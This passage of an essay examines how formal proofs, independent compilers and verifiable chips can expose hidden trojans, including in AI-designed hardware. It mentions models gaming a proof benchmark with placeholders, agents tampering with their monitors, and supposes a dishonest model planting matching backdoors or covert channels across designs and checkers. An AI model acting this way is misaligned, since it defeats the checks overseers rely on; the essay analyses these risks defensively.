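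Some honest designs need a longer proof. Suppose the chip stores its mode in two bits and uses 00, 01 and 10 but never 11. The motor might ignore the stop line in mode 11 because the designer never expected that mode to occur. The designer then has to prove that the chip starts in one of the other three modes and that no clock tick takes it from those modes to 11. This proof by induction covers runs of any length, so it rules out even a trojan that waits a trillion ticks before making the motor ignore the stop line.

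*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that produces machine-checked proofs with free tools. The tools look for a case that breaks a rule, and a language model repairs the RTL until they can't find one. The finished proof covers every state the circuit can reach. Verification of all kinds often takes 60 to 70 per cent of a chip's design time, so companies also have a commercial reason to automate it.

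### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out any trigger that blocks the stop line, but a hidden function might do something else. For example, it could stop the motor at a bad moment, which the rule allows. A chip that never runs the motor would also pass.

The buyer can do better by demanding a proof that M equals R AND (NOT S) in every state. This equivalence proof rules out any hidden function that changes the motor output. The buyer would need a similar formula for every other output, which is feasible for a motor controller but a lot of work for a processor.

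Even then, the chip could leak data through its power use, which the formulas don't cover. The factory could also build something other than the design. Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* describes one such change, the A2 trojan, which uses a capacitor as its trigger. Tegmark and Omohundro, who mention the same attack, suggest protected manufacturing and chips that are easier to inspect, but they list easier inspection as a problem for future research.

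### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson criticised the proposal in 2024, arguing mainly that proofs apply to symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proofs covered the logic of the design but not defective transistors, short circuits or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software and programming faults, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

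Dickson also thinks that nobody can write the most important specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that defining "dangerous" would require modeling what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

His last objection is the most relevant to hidden functions. A buyer may have a correct proof about a design and still not know whether the machine they received matches it. To find out, somebody would have to take the machine apart and compare it with the design, as the Bochum team did with its four chips.

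Omohundro replied that most of what he and Tegmark want is more mundane. A DNA machine could require a regulator's digital signature for every sequence, so it wouldn't have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and a proof could show that it never runs without a signature. He also said that engineers should design new systems to be easy to verify, since proving things about existing ones may be hopeless. As for physical models, bridge builders have rules and tables that work well, and an AI could prove that its bridge follows them.

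Another participant pointed out that those rules assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could follow all of them and still build a bridge that falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack available to a stated class of adversaries, which requires someone to list what those adversaries can do.

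His best example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed cells. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses the same cells can disturb their neighbours and flip bits it has no permission to change. Attackers can use this to steal encryption keys. The Toronto researchers who wrecked a model's accuracy with one flipped bit used a version of it. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false.

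Chip designers have tried to block the attack, but Omohundro thinks the attackers are winning. He would model the electrical effect, work out which memory access patterns flip bits, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. He doubts anything else would work.

I would expect this to help with Rowhammer itself, but the example supports Dickson at least as much.

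Until people discovered the effect, their models left it out, so a computer that was open to attack would have passed a proof based on those models. An AI system that designs memory chips might know of an effect that its customers don't. Still, finding and exploiting an unknown physical effect is much harder than adding 130 gates to a circuit, so a proof of the logic would remove the attacker's easiest option.

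Dickson's examples from biology matter less here, because a netlist is already a mathematical object and reasoning about it doesn't require simulating a human body. But it is still hard to list everything a design must not do. One participant said a programmer can prove that two motors never turn in opposite directions, but asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in somebody else's server.

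### Proofs written by AI

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at writing proofs, and it has, quickly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that language models' success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When the models wrote both the program and the proof from a specification, they succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny finds much of each proof automatically, while Lean leaves more of it to the user.

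These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 specifications. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and received the error messages after each one. Some answers evaded the check, for instance by using a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unproved step, so the team screened for such tricks. The team also inspected a sample of the specifications by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy.

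The specification for one of the sample tasks leaves room for a hidden function. The task is to add two binary numbers, written with the lowest digit first. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to have the right value. Extra zeros at the end don't change the value, so 011 and 01100 both mean six. A program with a hidden function could add zeros to its answers and use the number of zeros to reveal one of the inputs. It would still meet the specification, and its proof would be valid. Adding one more rule to the specification would close this covert channel, but someone would first have to notice the gap.

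The success rates are already out of date. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step. The project also uncovered a problem in one of the published arguments. Anthropic had published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a month before Axiom's announcement.

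To accept Axiom's proof, a person only needs to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and trust the kernel. Reading the whole proof at 200 lines an hour would take one person about 120 years of full-time work. Mathematicians agreed decades ago on what this theorem should state, but the buyer of a new chip has no such agreed statement unless the chip follows a published standard.

### A processor checked against its standard

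RISC-V has an official machine-readable description of what its instructions do. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to compare PicoRV32, a small open-source RISC-V processor, with that description. The agents wrote 77,580 lines of proof in about 13 hours.

PicoRV32 takes several clock ticks to execute each instruction, while the official description defines each instruction as a single step, which makes the two difficult to compare directly. An agent therefore wrote an intermediate model that executes one instruction per tick, and tested it on random inputs to find obvious mistakes. Other agents then proved separately that the processor matches the intermediate model and that the intermediate model matches the official description. Without the intermediate model, the agents ran out of time after 24 hours.

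They also found a real bug in PicoRV32. The FENCE instruction, which controls the order of memory accesses, contains a field that processors must ignore. If a program puts a register's number there, PicoRV32 sets that register to zero. Ordinary programs leave the field empty, so ordinary tests would probably miss the bug. It looks like an honest mistake, but a planted trigger could look the same. The paper also reports a complete proof for PicoRV32. Since the original design doesn't match the standard, that proof must cover a corrected version or leave this case out.

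The proof covers the 38 basic RISC-V instructions, so it doesn't restrict what the processor does with any other instruction. An attacker would put a secret instruction outside that list. Because the comparison takes place once per instruction, the proof also doesn't by itself stop the processor from sending a message by varying how long each instruction takes. A buyer could ask for further proofs on both points.

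Cao and colleagues also verified parts of larger chips. One, a unit from Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, had a 35,320-line model and took under seven hours to verify. A commercial equivalence checker had failed to finish it in 24 hours. A whole AI chip is much bigger, and the method currently handles only designs with a single clock.

Modern processors are harder to verify because they have several cores and execute instructions out of order to save time. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, proved such a design correct for any number of cores. AI agents wrote most of the proof. The agents could change its intermediate steps freely but needed permission to change the specification or the agreed hardware design. This is close to the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

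The researchers still had to understand the specification. When an agent adapted an existing one, they reviewed roughly 500 lines by hand. When the agent later added a group of instructions, its first version left out legitimate hardware behaviour, and the researchers had to suggest a better rule. The proof also treats memory as an ideal component, so it would not cover a trojan in the processor's caches.

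A published standard is less useful when an AI system invents new instructions. *LACE* (2026), a paper on AI-written extensions to RISC-V, warns that a language model may also make subtle mistakes in the reference model that engineers compare the design against. A dishonest language model could put the same hidden function in both the design and the reference model, so comparing them would not reveal it.

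### More than 300 lines to trust

The buyer has to trust more than the proof checker, which may be small. For PicoRV32, the official description is 56,482 lines of Lean. The program that translates the chip's RTL into Lean relies on Yosys, the synthesis program that gets most of its functions from outside libraries. Cao and colleagues tested their translator against standard simulators but did not prove it correct. If it left out the lines that contain a trojan, the agents would produce a proof that was valid for the translated design but did not cover the trojan in the actual chip.

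The checker can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug that came to light that year, a flaw that could make the checker accept a proof of something false. The post also explains that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before people rely on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, around 45 per cent of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet done these tests systematically. Mistakes are harder to fix in chips than in theorems, because a factory can't correct a chip it has already sold.

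Even a perfect 300-line checker depends on other software. The Python interpreter has several hundred thousand lines of code, which a compiler turned into machine code. The interpreter or the compiler could alter what the checker does without changing the checker's source code.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It works because programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the previous version.

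Thompson first changed the source code of a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this. He then made a second change, so that the compiler would recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source.

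The source was now clean, but whenever somebody used the working compiler to build a new one from that source, it put both changes back. A reviewer could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program without finding the password.

Thompson warned that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in microcode, the instructions built into a processor. A synthesis program could recognise a stop circuit and add a trigger to it. An equivalence checker from another source might catch the extra gates, unless it contained an exception for them.

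### Compiling with a second compiler

David Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a test for Thompson's attack, which he published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It needs a second compiler from an independent source. The tester has the suspect compiler and its source code, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will look different because another program produced it.
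2. Use this result to compile the same source again.
3. Use the suspect compiler to compile the source too, and compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3 bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the two outputs should be the same because the compilers that produced them behave identically. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, step 3 will copy it into its output but step 2 will not. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source, and some compilers need adjustment to do this.

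Wheeler used the test on GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second compiler. The second compiler doesn't have to be fast or free of bugs. It could even contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this test. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read. The compiler's owner can then use it to build the proof checker and the synthesis program.

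### When AI wrote both tools

Wheeler's test works because two teams that don't know each other are unlikely to plant matching backdoors. That reasoning fails if copies of one AI model wrote both compilers, because each copy might arrive at the same plan without communicating.

Suppose each of two proof checkers has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in 10,000. If half of the first checker's errors also occur in the second, because the same model wrote both, the chance rises to about one in 200. If the model deliberately made both checkers accept the same false proof, the second adds no protection against it.

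Using models from two companies would help, but both may have trained on the same public code, and one may have trained on the other's output. The two tools should also run on separate computers that neither model can change, since some of OpenAI's agents have tampered with the systems meant to monitor them.

Old software is a good source of tools that are independent of an untrusted AI. An AI system trained in 2026 can't have planted anything in a compiler that somebody stored on a disc in 2010 and kept offline. The old compiler might contain a human's backdoor, but that backdoor is unlikely to match one that an AI planted years later. An old computer would give similar protection against a trojan in a new processor.

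A proof checker is also small enough for people to write by hand. A buyer could have three engineers each write one without AI, in different programming languages, and accept only proofs that pass all three. Modern synthesis and chip layout programs are far too large for this, so it would be better to have AI-written tools produce a proof for each output and use the small checkers to verify the proof.

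### A slow chip that checks a fast one

None of these proofs covers a change made at the factory. In 2016 Riad Wahby and four colleagues proposed a way to deal with this, called verifiable ASICs (an ASIC is a chip designed for one particular job). A modern but untrusted factory makes a fast chip, and an older factory that the buyer trusts makes a slower one. The fast chip does the work and proves that each result is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof.

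This is worthwhile only if checking a result takes much less work than computing it. A simpler method, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, shows how that can be possible. Suppose that the fast chip multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and returns a table C. By the ordinary method this takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications. The slow chip picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

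A × (B × r) = C × r.

Each test takes about three million steps. If C is wrong, a test catches the error at least half the time, so after 20 tests with new random lists the chance of missing it is below one in a million. All 20 tests take about 60 million steps, or 6 per cent of the steps in the original multiplication. AI chips spend most of their time on multiplications like this.

The protocol that Wahby's team used handles a wider range of computations, but the fast chip has to do much more work to produce each proof, so the buyer loses most of the benefit of the modern factory. For some computations, the two chips together matched or exceeded the performance of the trusted chip alone. If the fast chip were 1,000 times as efficient as the slow, trusted one, and proving its results multiplied its work by 500, the two together would perform only twice as well as the slow chip, before counting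 the work of checking the proofs.

Abhi Shelat, a member of the team, told Communications of the ACM that the gap between theory and practice was still formidable and that the research covered only a limited class of circuits. The method also detects only wrong results, so the fast chip could still leak data through its power use or stop working on a secret signal. If it stopped, a buyer who needs the machine to keep running would have to switch to the slow chip.
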